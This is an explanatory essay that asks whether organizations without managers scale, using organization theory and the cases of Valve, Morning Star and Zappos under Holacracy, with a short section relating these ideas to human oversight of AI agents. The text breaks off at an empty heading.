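# Does Coordination Without Hierarchy Scale, and What Does That Mean for AI Oversight?

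## What is hierarchy, and what would it mean to do without it?

An organization has a hierarchy when some members have a standing right to direct, overrule or remove others. Most companies, armies, hospitals and government departments run this way. *Self-managing organizations* (Lee and Edmondson, 2017) traces the corporate version, with its layers of managers between owners and workers, to the large capitalist enterprises of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

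Some groups work without hierarchy. A handful of firms have no managers, volunteers write encyclopedias and operating systems although nobody assigns them the work, and developers have begun to run groups of AI agents in which no agent is in charge. These are exceptions, and most firms still rest on authority, as the organization theorist Phanish Puranam observes in INSEAD Knowledge's *What "Boss-less" Firms Can Teach Us*. He leaves open whether people can choose their own work and govern themselves on a large scale. The question also comes up in debates about AI, because people currently control AI systems through a hierarchy.

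### Four meanings of one word

Talk of "flat" organizations tends to run four different things together.

One kind of hierarchy is authority, the right to decide and to overrule. Another is status, the respect a person has in the eyes of others. Romme (2021), in *Ladders of Authority, Status, Responsibility and Ideology*, distinguishes the two by their source. Authority comes from an organization's constitution or statutes, usually in writing. It starts with the people at the top, who delegate some of it, partly because they can't attend to everything. Status comes from seniority, experience or expertise as colleagues perceive them, so removing a statute will not remove it. It shifts more easily than authority does and arises mainly among people who deal with each other every day.

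Hierarchy can also mean a route for information, including who reports to whom, who hears what first, and whom one may approach directly. Lee and Edmondson mention the unwritten rules about speaking that tend to develop around managers, such as never criticizing the boss's ideas or going over the boss's head.

The remaining sense of hierarchy is nesting, in which teams sit inside departments and departments inside a company. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon noted that the word had generally referred to a boss and a set of subordinates, and he deliberately extended it to any system whose parts have parts of their own. A living cell is a hierarchy in this sense, even though nothing in it gives orders.

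An animal hospital might have an owner, a surgical team of four and a ward team of five. The owner can overrule anyone, news passes between the teams through the head nurse, and everyone defers to the oldest surgeon, who has seen every kind of fracture. If the owner gives up the right to overrule, that authority is gone, but the two teams still belong to one hospital, news still passes through the head nurse, and the oldest surgeon's opinion still settles most arguments. The owner could instead keep that right and put every message on a screen that all nine staff can read. News would then no longer depend on the head nurse, but the owner's authority would be unchanged.

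Real firms show the same separation. Lee and Edmondson point out that roles at the online retailer Zappos were still nested inside larger groups after its managers had gone, and that status mattered a great deal at the games company Valve. An informal hierarchy consists of lasting differences in influence that aren't recorded in any rule or title, and a group can have a steep one even when its charter declares everyone equal. *Seeking Self-Organization in Self-Governing Systems* argues that many of the best-known cases of people organizing themselves actually depend on informal leaders or on a consensus process that binds the whole group.

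Doing without hierarchy, in the strict sense, means that no member of a group has standing authority to direct, overrule or remove the others. In such a peer arrangement, members coordinate and check each other. The group may still have sub-teams and respected elders.

### The problems every organization has to solve

The work a boss does still has to be done when there is no boss. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, offer a way to list that work. They define an organization as a group of agents with a recognizable boundary and a common goal to which members' efforts are expected to contribute. They argue that any such group must solve four problems: breaking its goal into tasks, matching the tasks to members, giving members a reason to do them, and giving members the information they need to do them and coordinate with one another.

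The editors of a traditional encyclopedia solve all four problems centrally. They draw up the list of articles, assign them to experts, pay the experts, pass information among them and decide what goes into print. But Puranam and colleagues stress that while every organization faces these problems, the solutions can differ. Contributors can choose their own tasks, and they can work for interest or reputation instead of a salary. Even the information problem can be solved in two quite different ways. An organization can open rich communication channels so that people can consult each other, or it can issue plans and standards so that they seldom need to.

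Puranam and colleagues call solutions to the four problems both necessary and sufficient for an organization to exist. By a "solution" they mean only some mapping from goals to tasks, tasks to people, rewards to people and information to people, even if another mapping would serve the goal far better. A chaotic charity that divides its labour very badly still counts as an organization under this definition. The list is therefore useful for checking what a group without bosses has to replace, but not for judging whether the replacement works.

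Disputes are not among the four. The closest item is a fifth, "exception management", in *The Organizational Analytics E-Book* (Puranam and Clement, 2020). Since no set of solutions is perfect or permanent, an organization needs a way to solve its problems again when a case falls outside the plan. A quarrel over who owns a job is one such case. Disputes deserve a separate place on the list because colleagues can divide work, share information and even set each other's pay by agreement, but a dispute means that agreement has failed. A boss can end a dispute by deciding it, while a group of peers needs a vote, an arbitrator, a rule or a way to separate.

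*What makes self-managing organizations novel?* (Martela, 2019) compares how three idealized types of organization handle these matters. The first is the sociologist Max Weber's classic bureaucracy. The second is the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's "adhocracy", in which teams run much of their own work but managers can still step in. The third is the firm without managers. Martela expects real organizations to mix the three. The rough summary below sorts his contrast between bureaucracy and the firm without managers under five problems, with the bureaucratic answer to disputes taken from Lee and Edmondson.

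| Problem | Bureaucracy | Self-managing organization |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Top management names the tasks, and each layer below splits them further | Top management and individual employees can both create tasks |
| Assigning it | Managers allot tasks to subordinates | Employees have wide freedom to decide which roles to fill |
| Sharing information | Narrow tasks and exact instructions, so that few people need the wider picture | Everyone can see all key information; coordinating roles and IT systems link the teams |
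| Rewarding effort | Supervisors hand out bonuses and promotions and watch for shirking | Peers often settle pay and watch each other for shirking |
| Settling disputes | The manager's decision prevails | An explicit procedure for resolving conflicts |

Every entry in the right-hand column requires ordinary members to spend time on something a manager would otherwise do for them.

### Self-management and mere delegation

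Nearly every modern firm claims to "empower" its staff, so the word "flat" does little to distinguish one firm from another. Lee and Edmondson, who reviewed 95 articles on less hierarchical organizing, complain that the literature lumps firms that soften the managerial hierarchy together with firms that abandon it. They reserve the term "self-managing organizations" for the second group, firms that "radically decentralize authority in a formal and systematic way throughout the organization".

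Each part of the definition excludes something. "Radically" means that nobody reports to a manager any more. This rules out ordinary delegation, because a manager who delegates a decision can take it back, and Lee and Edmondson observe that managers often do so in a disagreement or a crisis, when it matters most. "Formal" means that explicit rules, in a handbook or a written constitution, set out who may decide what, so that the arrangement does not depend on one manager's goodwill. "Throughout" excludes the self-managed production team, a common reform since the middle of the twentieth century, which runs its own shift while the layers above it stay the same. A company also fails to meet the definition if it invites everyone to comment on strategy but leaves the decision to executives.

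Lee and Edmondson compare the change to the end of feudalism. Employees gain something like property rights over their own work, and no one can override those rights just by being the boss. Somebody must still set priorities, monitor progress and give feedback, but that authority is limited. It depends on the consent of the people it covers, stops at a defined boundary, or expires.

The definition is less demanding than the word "radical" suggests. Lee and Edmondson distinguish six areas of decision: strategy, organizational design, allocation of people and money, execution of work, monitoring of work, and personnel matters such as hiring and firing. They require that employees have full authority only over execution. At Morning Star, a tomato processor and one of their three leading examples, the founder still decides strategy, and at Zappos, senior staff and the personnel department still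 hire and fire. On a strict reading, both companies keep a good deal of hierarchy.

Elected leaders complicate the definition of hierarchy further, since a cooperative may give its chair the power to overrule a member. Lee and Edmondson treat this power as different in kind from managerial authority, because members confer it and can revoke it, whereas employees cannot dismiss their manager.

Under the definition, a firm whose rules of self-management have become merely symbolic no longer counts as self-managing. That is a reasonable use of the term, but evidence drawn only from firms that still qualify leaves out the failures.

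### Three tests, and what scale means

A group that exists without bosses has found some solution to the problems above, but not necessarily a good one. How good it is depends on three other things, which the animal hospital can illustrate.

Coherence means that the parts of an organization do work that fits together and serves a common aim. The hospital lacks it if the surgeons book six operations for a day when the ward has two free cages.

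Accountability means that an identifiable person must answer for a decision and that others can make that person bear the consequences. If a dog dies of a wrong dose, the person responsible for the dose can be identified and can lose pay, position or licence. In a managerial hierarchy, responsibility passes up from each subordinate to the manager above. The psychologist Elliott Jaques, whom Romme cites, held that only hierarchy can employ large numbers of people and keep it clear who answers for what. Martela describes the rival view, in which colleagues answer mainly to each other. Much of the argument between defenders and critics of hierarchy is about whether colleagues can actually make each other bear the consequences of their decisions.

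Error correction means finding mistakes and undoing them before they spread, as when a nurse at an animal hospital notices the wrong dose on a chart before a second dog receives it. It can succeed even when accountability fails. If anyone may amend the chart and nobody signs it, the hospital may catch mistakes quickly but never learn who made them. Puranam and colleagues describe something similar at Wikipedia, which relies on knowledgeable readers to spot and fix factual errors. For libellous or malicious content, which could do more harm, Wikipedia's founder said publicly that he felt compelled to use his authority.

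That is one reason to be careful with the word "scale". Growth usually means more members, but head count alone can mislead. Forty people building one aircraft have far more to coordinate than nine thousand people who each tend a separate garden. Martela expects self-management to do best where units depend little on one another, so a large self-managing firm of nearly independent teams would be weaker evidence that self-management scales than its size suggests. Scale therefore has to include interdependence (how far one member's work depends on another's) and stakes (how much damage a mistake does and how hard it is to reverse). An arrangement that passes all three tests with ten thousand loosely connected members and minor errors may still fail them with fifty members whose work is tightly linked and whose errors are fatal.

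### AI agents and the people above them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. To fix a bug, an agent might search the code, write a patch, run the tests and revise the patch if a test fails. Developers also run many agents together. Often one of them, called the orchestrator, divides the work among the others and checks or combines their results. In other designs, the agents exchange messages and proposals as peers.

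Puranam and Clement remark in passing that ants and computer networks face the same basic problems of organization as people do. But Puranam and colleagues base their list of these problems on two assumptions about people, that they can take in only so much information and that they need some reward for their efforts. The first assumption applies reasonably well to AI agents. The second is doubtful, since an agent earns no wage and its developer has shaped its behaviour in training before the work begins. Findings about how pay or promotion holds a firm together may therefore not apply to agents.

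Authority does have a counterpart, held mostly by people. The developer trains the model, sets the outer limits on its behaviour and can retrain or withdraw it. The operator, typically a business that builds a product on the model, gives it standing instructions within those limits. The user makes requests within what the operator allows. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, whoever runs a copy takes over much of the developer's power. Human oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do and to correct, stop or replace them, and in this form it is a hierarchy in the strict sense. Those below cannot revoke it, which is the feature Lee and Edmondson single out in managerial authority.

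An orchestrator's authority over other agents is delegated by people, who can take it back. Removing the orchestrator is therefore a separate step from removing human oversight. A hundred agents that coordinate as equals still work inside a hierarchy as long as someone has the right to switch them off. Only the more radical proposals, which would make AI systems the peers of their overseers, would change that right. To oversee an agent, an operator needs both the authority to stop it and enough information to tell what it is doing.

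## Why should growth create a need for hierarchy?

The usual argument starts from the number of possible pairs in a group. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, since each person can pair with n−1 others and n(n−1) counts every pair twice. Ten people have 45 pairs and a thousand people have 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in members brings more than a ten-thousandfold increase in pairs. If each pair in the larger group spent five minutes a week keeping in touch, every member would spend about 83 hours a week on it.

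### Counting the links

Managers cut this number drastically. Suppose each manager directs ten people, a *span of control* of ten. A thousand workers need 100 managers, who need ten senior managers, who need one person at the top. That makes 111 managers and 1,110 reporting links, one for everybody except the person at the top. A message between two workers crosses at most six links, three up and three down.

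A group can also avoid most of the links without having managers or letting anyone overrule anyone else. The thousand workers could form 100 teams of ten, in which everyone talks to everyone, and each team could send a representative to talk to the other 99 representatives. That takes 4,500 links within teams and 4,950 between representatives, which together are under 2 percent of the original number.

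| Arrangement of 1,000 workers | Links | Most contacts for one person | Longest route between two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 499,500 | 999 | 1 link |
| Tree of managers, span of ten | 1,110 | 11 | 6 links |
| 100 teams with representatives | 9,450 | 108 | 3 links |

Whether the representatives can cope depends on how much the teams need to communicate. The ten people in a team have 990 colleagues elsewhere, so each representative handles communication for 9,900 pairs of workers. If one pair in a thousand has something to settle on a given day, the representative has about ten conversations to handle. If one pair in ten does, there are 990, and the arrangement breaks down. A flat organization can therefore scale when the work is divided so that people settle most things inside their own team.

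The tree also depends on dividing the work cleanly. In 450,000 of the pairs, the two workers' only common superior is the person at the top. If one in a thousand of those pairs needed to exchange a message each day, and every message followed the reporting lines, 450 messages a day would go through that person, far more than any representative would handle. A tree of managers is therefore worse than the flat network at relaying messages. It works because managers settle most matters lower down, or decide from a summary and never pass the details on.

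Further growth strains the flat network too. Ten thousand workers would have a thousand representatives, with 499,500 links among them. They could solve this by grouping every ten teams into a cluster and having each cluster send one representative to the rest. That would bring the total, including links within teams, down to 54,450. The arithmetic is a good argument for nesting, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the right to give orders.

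### When a division into teams works

Simon described systems that divide well as "nearly decomposable," meaning that the interactions between their parts are weak but not negligible. His example was a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm after a few hours, although the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

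Over a short period, then, each room is almost independent of the others. Over a long period, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track these changes. A team whose job is nearly separate is like one of these rooms. Its representative can give the other teams a short summary because they don't need the details.

Simon also argued that nesting protects work from interruption. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. This takes 111 assemblies per watch instead of one, but Hora loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If each man has a one in a hundred chance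 of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, Tempus will finish only about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to produce a watch. Hora's advantage comes entirely from the design of the watch, and nobody in the parable directs anyone else's work.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common, and that departmental boundaries in organizations worked much like the walls of his building. *Complex systems* (2011) objects that social life often doesn't divide this way. Labour unions and business lobbies, for example, play a large part in politics without being part of the state, and one lobby may influence both a government's policy and a healthcare company's strategy. The same problem occurs within companies, where a shortage of cash or a flaw in a shared computer system affects every department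 at once. There will always be some matters that no team can settle alone, and the economic arguments for authority are mainly about those.

### Why firms replace bargaining with authority

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist. Prices already coordinate specialists who have never met, so he rejected some economists' view that specialized work would collapse into chaos unless somebody directed it. He argued that firms exist because using prices has a cost. People have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Inside a firm, a worker makes one contract with the employer instead of a series with co-workers.

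A central agent with no power to command could reduce the number of contracts just as well. For Coase, employment is distinctive because the contract leaves the specific work open. In return for pay, the worker agrees to obey the employer's directions within certain limits. This suits both sides when the future is hard to forecast. A warehouse owner who can't say in March whether October's work will be packing, loading or counting stock can hire someone for all three and choose each morning. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Simon's later, formal version of this idea. An employer has authority over a worker when the worker lets the employer choose what they will do, and the worker will normally accept only choices from a limited set, the "area of acceptance".

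The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972, however, that employment is a voluntary contract like any other and involves no power. A Mises Institute article contrasts their view with those of Coase and Simon. Alchian and Demsetz are right that a worker can quit much as a customer can change grocers. But while the contract lasts, the employer decides whatever it leaves open and the worker complies, rather than the two renegotiating each time something unforeseen comes up.

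Coase compared firms with markets, and a group of equals is neither. In *Markets and Hierarchies*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1973) considered peer groups whose members work together and share their income, with no subordination. He granted that these groups have advantages. Members may put in effort out of commitment that no wage would have bought, and they can insure each other against bad luck. But joint decisions take time and effort. If a group owns a machine that only one person can use at a time, several rotas might work equally well, and the members still have to agree on one. They may eventually do so through discussion, but it would be simpler for somebody to impose a rota. This is only a weak argument for bosses because, as Williamson noted, the person who imposes the rota may be no more than first among equals.

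He thought free riding was more serious. Suppose that members' weekly output ranges evenly from $600 to $1,400, that everyone is paid the average, $1,000, and that members leave if they are paid over $200 less than they produce. Everyone who produces over $1,200 leaves. The average then falls to $900, so those who produce over $1,100 leave too. This continues until nobody who produces more than $1,000 is left and the average is $800. To prevent this, the group has to identify weak applicants before admitting them, which is difficult. A supervisor can admit people more freely, watch what they do and adjust their pay.

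Peers have their own remedies. Williamson listed ribbing, then reasoned appeals, then withdrawing social benefits, and finally ostracism, though he expected supervision to work better. His example also depends on equal pay. In the firms Martela describes, where colleagues often set each other's pay, productive members would have less reason to leave.

One supervisor can watch only so many people before losing track of the details, so a larger firm needs several groups and some way to connect them. Williamson's example was the "inside contracting" system, which many New England factories used from about the Civil War until the First World War. The owner supplied the building, machines and raw materials. Contractors inside the factory each ran a stage of production, hired their own workers and received a negotiated price per piece. The contractors hid information, delayed improvements when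 a new price was due, and took poor care of the owner's machines. Half-finished goods piled up between stages. In Williamson's explanation, owners eventually turned the contractors into employed department managers because an order could then settle disputes that had led to costly haggling.

This is good evidence that bargaining between linked workshops is expensive. We can learn less from it about peer groups, because the contractors had separate incomes to defend and did not pool their earnings.

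*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), gives the general version of the argument. The need for hierarchy depends mainly on whether the parties have made investments that would lose value elsewhere, and on how badly events can upset their plans. A supplier that builds a press to make doors for one model of car can't easily use it for anything else, and the carmaker can't quickly find another supplier. If demand suddenly changes in a way the contract didn't foresee, each side can exploit the other's dependence. Common ownership puts both stages of production under one boss, who can order an adjustment. By 2006 there were more than 800 empirical tests of the theory, and Williamson cites a review that found them broadly supportive.

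Those tests are mostly about whether a firm makes something itself or buys it from outside. A company without managers also puts successive stages of production under one owner, so the tests support common ownership of tightly linked work much more directly than they support having managers.

### Passing hard problems upward

The economist Luis Garicano proposed a different reason for layers, scarce knowledge, which would apply even if everybody were honest. In his model, some production problems are common and others are rare. Teaching every worker to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a specialist, who in turn passes on whatever is too hard.

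Suppose 1,000 workers each meet one problem a day and can solve nine out of ten, so they pass on 100. If a specialist can deal with ten a day, ten specialists are enough, and if they also solve nine out of ten, one top expert receives the last ten. The firm has trained eleven people to handle difficult problems instead of a thousand, but those eleven must spend time listening to questions. When communication becomes easier, each expert can serve more workers, who then need to know less. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, workers can solve more problems alone and ask for help less often.

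Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* surveys the work that followed, on subjects from wage inequality to offshoring, and reports that early empirical studies confirmed many of the main implications.

The experts in this model answer questions, though, which doesn't require the authority to give orders. A family doctor who refers a patient to a heart specialist isn't the specialist's subordinate. Garicano's argument explains why a large organization would have a pyramid of expertise, with most questions travelling towards a few people. Those people need authority only if someone has to decide whose question comes first, or if workers would otherwise ignore the answers.

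### The case against the center

The economist Friedrich Hayek believed that the most useful knowledge often can't be passed up a hierarchy. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a surplus stock or a ship about to sail half empty. A central office works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. This directly challenges Simon's example of a single thermometer, because a summary is enough only when the details don't matter outside the room. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

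That person still needs to know how a decision fits in with everyone else's. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Tens of thousands of people then use less tin or produce more substitutes, though nobody orders them to and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, and a foreman is much closer to the work than a planning board is, so his argument applies with most force to the upper layers of large firms. Messages between those layers and the workers also deteriorate on the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe Williamson's 1967 model of this loss. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and assumed that losses compound from layer to layer. If 90 percent of an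 instruction survives the first step and 95 percent of the remainder survives the second, 85.5 percent reaches the worker. In the tree of 1,000 workers, with 90 percent surviving each step, 73 percent of an order from the top would reach the bottom, and only 53 percent of a message would survive the six links between distant workers. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, including one in which eighteen people in turn copied the previous person's drawing, and what began as an owl ended as a recognizable cat.

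A firm can remove levels by giving each manager more subordinates, but each subordinate then gets less attention. If each manager has ten subordinates, 100 workers need three levels, including their own, compared with four if each manager has five. The better choice depends on whether the firm loses more through hurried supervision or through the extra level.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn use a computer simulation to extend the model over time, and conclude that any organization must eventually become uncontrollable, even in a stable environment and even if it isn't hierarchical. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulation assumes that garbled messages are never corrected. A worker who can read the original order, or ask a colleague in another department, can correct what a manager got wrong. But they are right that removing bosses doesn't remove distortion, since messages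 between teams in the flat network above still pass through two representatives.

Prices avoid this by replacing messages with a signal everybody can see. Common standards and shared work can do the same. Printer makers and paper mills rarely need to talk because both work to the same paper sizes. People doing a jigsaw at a shared table can see which gaps remain and add a piece without asking anyone. If 1,000 people each consult one common standard or shared piece of work, they need 1,000 links instead of 499,500, and no message passes through a chain of intermediaries.

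Each substitute has limits. Prices discipline people poorly when there is only one possible buyer and one possible seller, as with the car doors. A standard reduces the need for discussion only after somebody has chosen it, and a bad one is hard to change once thousands of people rely on it. People can coordinate well through shared work if they can see its state and undo each other's mistakes, as they can with a jigsaw but not with surgery.

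Authority creates another problem that even a well-informed boss can't avoid. Williamson's Nobel lecture explains why a large firm can't guarantee doing at least as well as a collection of small firms by leaving its units alone and stepping in only when that would help. An owner with the right to intervene can also use it badly. The owner can't credibly promise to hold back, and controls the accounts that would show who gained from an intervention. The units behave differently too, taking less care of equipment that belongs to someone else.

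For such reasons Coase expected a firm to stop growing when organizing one more transaction inside it would cost as much as buying on the market. He thought the costs of organizing would rise as a firm's activities became more scattered and varied. Inventions could move the limit either way, since a telephone helps a manager direct a distant branch but also helps an outsider sell to the firm. The business history of the late twentieth century fits this view. According to the economic historians Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin, by the 1980s more specialized rivals were often outperforming the classic large integrated corporations, even in those corporations' core businesses. The rivals generally had bosses too, so their success is evidence against very large hierarchies but provides little evidence about firms without bosses.

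### Where hierarchy should pay most

Hayek and Williamson both start from the fact that circumstances keep changing, but Hayek recommends leaving decisions to people on the spot, while Williamson explains why a boss may be worth having. Williamson reconciled the two views by distinguishing adjustments that can be made separately from those that must be made jointly. A manufacturer that uses tin can cut back without consulting anyone, and its decision will still fit in with everyone else's. Markets and independent teams suit this kind of adjustment. But when a snowstorm closes an airline's main airport, the airline can't reschedule crews, planes and gates separately, because each plane needs a crew in the same city. Joint adjustments like this favour having somebody who can decide for all the parts at once.

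The theory therefore predicts that hierarchy will help most where tasks are interdependent, urgent and hard to divide. When a task is urgent, groups that need a long discussion to agree are at a disadvantage, because a tolerable decision now is worth more than a better one tomorrow. When a task is hard to divide, a group can't easily reduce the need for coordination by splitting it into independent parts. In his 1973 paper, Williamson called two work groups separable if a buffer stock would remove the dependence between them. A workshop with a week's supply of parts can keep working through a two-day delay next door, but an operating theatre has no such buffer because operations can't be done in advance and stored.

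One problem with this prediction is that interdependent work also sends the most information toward the center, where overload and distortion are worst. A boss should therefore help most when one person can still understand the whole situation, as a ship's captain usually can, and less when nobody can. Urgent work may also need a commander only until the emergency ends.

If the theory is right, a firm that has grown large without managers should have used buffer stocks, common standards or internal prices to make its teams less dependent on one another. Its worst disputes should arise between teams where it could not reduce that dependence.

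## Which companies have run without managers, and what happened as they grew?

Companies that call themselves bossless range from a few hundred employees to tens of thousands, and some have removed managers from daily work but from little else. Valve, the games company, lets employees choose their own projects. Morning Star, the tomato processor, relies on written promises between colleagues. Zappos, which Amazon owns, began adopting a rulebook called Holacracy in 2013. The table summarizes Lee and Edmondson's account of who made which decisions at each company.

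| Decision | Valve | Zappos under Holacracy | Morning Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and firing | Chief executive has the final say | Personnel staff and senior members | Work groups, usually after consulting influential colleagues |
| Pay | Peers assess each other | Personnel specialists, using feedback from colleagues | An elected committee, using feedback from colleagues |
| People and money | Employees choose which games to work on | The lead of each team assigns them, but anyone can turn down a role | Colleagues negotiate, within what the company already expects of them |
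| Conflicts | Persuasion within and between project teams | A formal meeting procedure | A formal procedure and an elected committee |
| Strategy | Mostly the sum of employees' project choices; executives decide on new markets | Chief executive | Founder |

Each company kept at least one important power at the top, where employees can't vote it away. Even at Valve, whose handbook for new employees says nobody reports to anybody else, the chief executive can dismiss people.

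### Valve and Morning Star

A developer at Valve who wants to make a game has to persuade enough colleagues to work on it. Each team has a lead, but the role passes from one person to another and carries no lasting authority. Valve's handbook accepts temporary structures like this, but warns against any that last a long time or that the group didn't create for itself.

Valve has been very successful without managers, but it has stayed at a few hundred people, so its success is little evidence that the method survives growth. Lee and Edmondson doubt that a company run mainly by conversation could become large and complex. Valve's work is also unusually easy to divide, because the people making one game depend heavily on each other but very little on the people making another, and no project has to pass through a marketing or engineering department. Valve can also afford wasted effort, because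 it owns Steam, the leading online shop for computer games, whose commissions could pay for many abandoned projects.

Morning Star's operations are more interdependent. Tomatoes spoil, so the harvest, trucks and factories have to keep pace with each other. Chris Rufer, who founded the company in 1970, proposed that each employee write a "Colleague Letter of Understanding". *The colleague letter of understanding* describes it as a list of the writer's commitments to the colleagues who rely on them, rather than a job description or an employment contract.

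The person who runs an evaporator, for example, might promise the packing crew a certain number of tons of paste an hour and name the measurements that will show whether the promise is kept. The crew might promise in return to clear the line within a set time. They renegotiate these terms at least once a year, and everyone can read everyone else's letters on the company's software. If the paste runs short, the packing crew has to take it up with the person at the evaporator, because Morning Star makes the people who received a commitment responsible for acting when it is broken, according to Management Innovation eXchange's *Meet the Winners*. When two colleagues can't settle a dispute themselves, they follow a written procedure that brings in other colleagues, with Rufer as the last resort.

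Williamson found haggling among the contractors in New England factories, who earned a price per piece and so had a reason to hold out for a better one. People negotiating at Morning Star don't have that reason. An elected committee sets their pay, so they don't earn more by driving a hard bargain over paste.

The company's best-known admirer, the management writer Gary Hamel, argued in *First let's fire all the managers* that managers are expensive, slow decisions down and make large mistakes more likely, and that Morning Star proves a company can have discipline without them. GovLoop's *Fire All the Managers*, a summary of Hamel's article, gives the company's size as $700 million and repeats an estimate that managers take about a third of the payroll in most organizations. Removing them could save a lot of money, though some of the saving would be offset by the hours colleagues spend writing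 letters and sitting on committees. One company can prove only that running without managers is possible. Lee and Edmondson rate Morning Star low both on the knowledge its work demands and on how fast its market changes. Tons of paste are also easy to count, so colleagues can check a promise to produce them in a way they couldn't check a promise to write good software.

### How a Holacracy circle works

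Zappos is more informative about growth because it had about 1,500 employees and many departments that depended on each other, and it let journalists watch. Its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, thought it was slower than when it had 150 people. He often cited research that productivity per resident rises by 15 percent when a city doubles in size, whereas companies become less productive per employee as they grow. He concluded that a company should be run more like a city. But most people in a city work for employers, who usually have managers.

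Brian Robertson developed Holacracy at his software company, Ternary. It replaces jobs with roles, each with a written purpose and a list of what others may expect from whoever fills it. One person usually fills several roles. Two years after Zappos began using Holacracy, its employees had an average of 7.4 roles each.

Related roles form a circle, which is roughly a team. Whoever fills a role decides how to do its work, within the circle's policies. Any member can propose a change to a role or policy at a "governance meeting", and the proposal passes unless someone raises a valid objection. According to *Governance Process*, an explanation from the organization behind Holacracy, the objector must show that the change would hurt the circle, that it would limit one of the objector's own roles, and that it would create a new problem rather than leave an existing one unsolved. The circle then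 has to amend the proposal to resolve the objection.

Reingold (2016), in *How a Radical Shift Left Zappos Reeling*, recounts that a Zappos employee wanted to let dogs into the office. Before Holacracy, anybody could have blocked the idea by mentioning allergies, but now the question was whether it was "safe enough to try". Hsieh opposed the idea and lost. Dogs that passed a behavioural test could come in, and people with allergies got dog-free zones.

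Under the *Holacracy Constitution*, circles sit inside larger circles, which have more power. A circle can give one of its roles control of the company website, for example, but it may still set policies for the website that override the role's own. Whoever fills a role automatically leads any circle that forms inside it, so leadership passes down from the larger circle. SSV Network's *Article 5*, another copy of the rules, also gives the smaller circle a representative in the larger one, with the same power to speak for the smaller circle as its lead has. If members disagree about what a rule means, their circle's secretary decides. According to Animal Think Tank's *Holacracy Constitution Summary*, they can appeal to the larger circle's secretary, who may overrule the first. Members also need authorization to spend money.

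Holacracy removes the boss who can tell an employee how to code a feature, but it is not strictly a peer arrangement, because higher circles can overrule lower ones. Its novelty is that it assigns powers to written roles, which ordinary members can propose to change.

The system was less tidy in practice. Reingold watched a ten-person meeting of the training circle, where the lead did almost all the talking and made requests until somebody agreed to each task, much as a considerate manager might. Every employee had 100 "people points" to distribute among circles, but some reported that leads wouldn't approve as many points as they needed. Those who couldn't fill their time went to a holding area called "the Beach". By 2016 Zappos had split the Beach into two paths, one of which gave employees two weeks to find a circle or leave the company. A lead who withheld points could therefore put someone's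 job at risk, even with no right to fire them.

Holacracy also had no method for setting pay. Zappos added badges, which employees earned for skills such as coding in Java. It had to guarantee that nobody's pay would fall in 2016 while it worked out what the badges were worth.

### What the 18 percent who left can show

In March 2015, Hsieh announced in a memo that Zappos would have no more managers of people after 30 April. Anyone unwilling to commit to the new system could resign with three months' pay or a month's pay for each year of service, whichever was greater. Business Insider reported that 210 people took the offer by the deadline. About 150 others, who were moving the company's website onto Amazon's servers, had until January 2016 to decide, and 50 of them accepted. The total of 260 was about 18 percent of the staff.

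An offer of severance pay attracts people who were already planning to leave, and some long-serving Zappos employees stood to receive more than a year's salary. Many newspapers nonetheless treated the 18 percent who accepted as a verdict on Holacracy. Hsieh told Ferenstein, in *The Zappos Exodus Wasn’t About Holacracy, Says Tony Hsieh*, that about 20 percent of staff left in an ordinary year and about 30 percent in 2015. Reingold counted another 11 percent who left that year without a package, for a total of 29 percent. If a fifth of the staff would have left anyway, roughly half of the 18 percent were ordinary departures and the rest were extra.

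Even the extra departures have several possible causes. Zappos had recently changed its sales strategy and its software, and some contented employees will accept a generous offer so they can travel or start a business. Hsieh guessed that half of those who took the money had reasons unrelated to self-management, though he had an interest in believing this. The ordinary departure rate is also uncertain, because the years Zappos cited for it, 2013 and 2014, came after Holacracy had begun to spread through the company.

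Hsieh suggested that the headline should have been that 82 percent turned the offer down. That figure is no better as a measure of support, since people also stay in jobs they dislike because they need the salary. A useful comparison would be a similar company that made the same offer without reorganizing.

The managers' choices are puzzling. Quartz's *Zappos only lost 7% of its managers in its recent employee exodus* found that only 20 of the 210 people who left in the first round were managers, and that 18 percent of non-managers left (a separate figure from the overall 18 percent). That seems to rule out a simple revolt by managers who had lost their power. But Zappos's chief operating officer told Business Insider that the 50 who left later were mostly people and project managers, who would have had to find something entirely new to do.

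In early 2016, Hsieh told staff that Zappos's scores had fallen on 48 of 58 questions in *Fortune*'s survey of the best companies to work for. Two of the worst results were on whether management had a clear view of where the organization was going and whether managers avoided playing favourites. Holacracy may have made employees less happy, at least for a while. Severance pay can't explain their answers, but the other upheavals might. Zappos still said it had met its profit goal for 2015, and its targets for that year included a 77.9 percent increase in operating profit.

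### What Zappos kept and dropped

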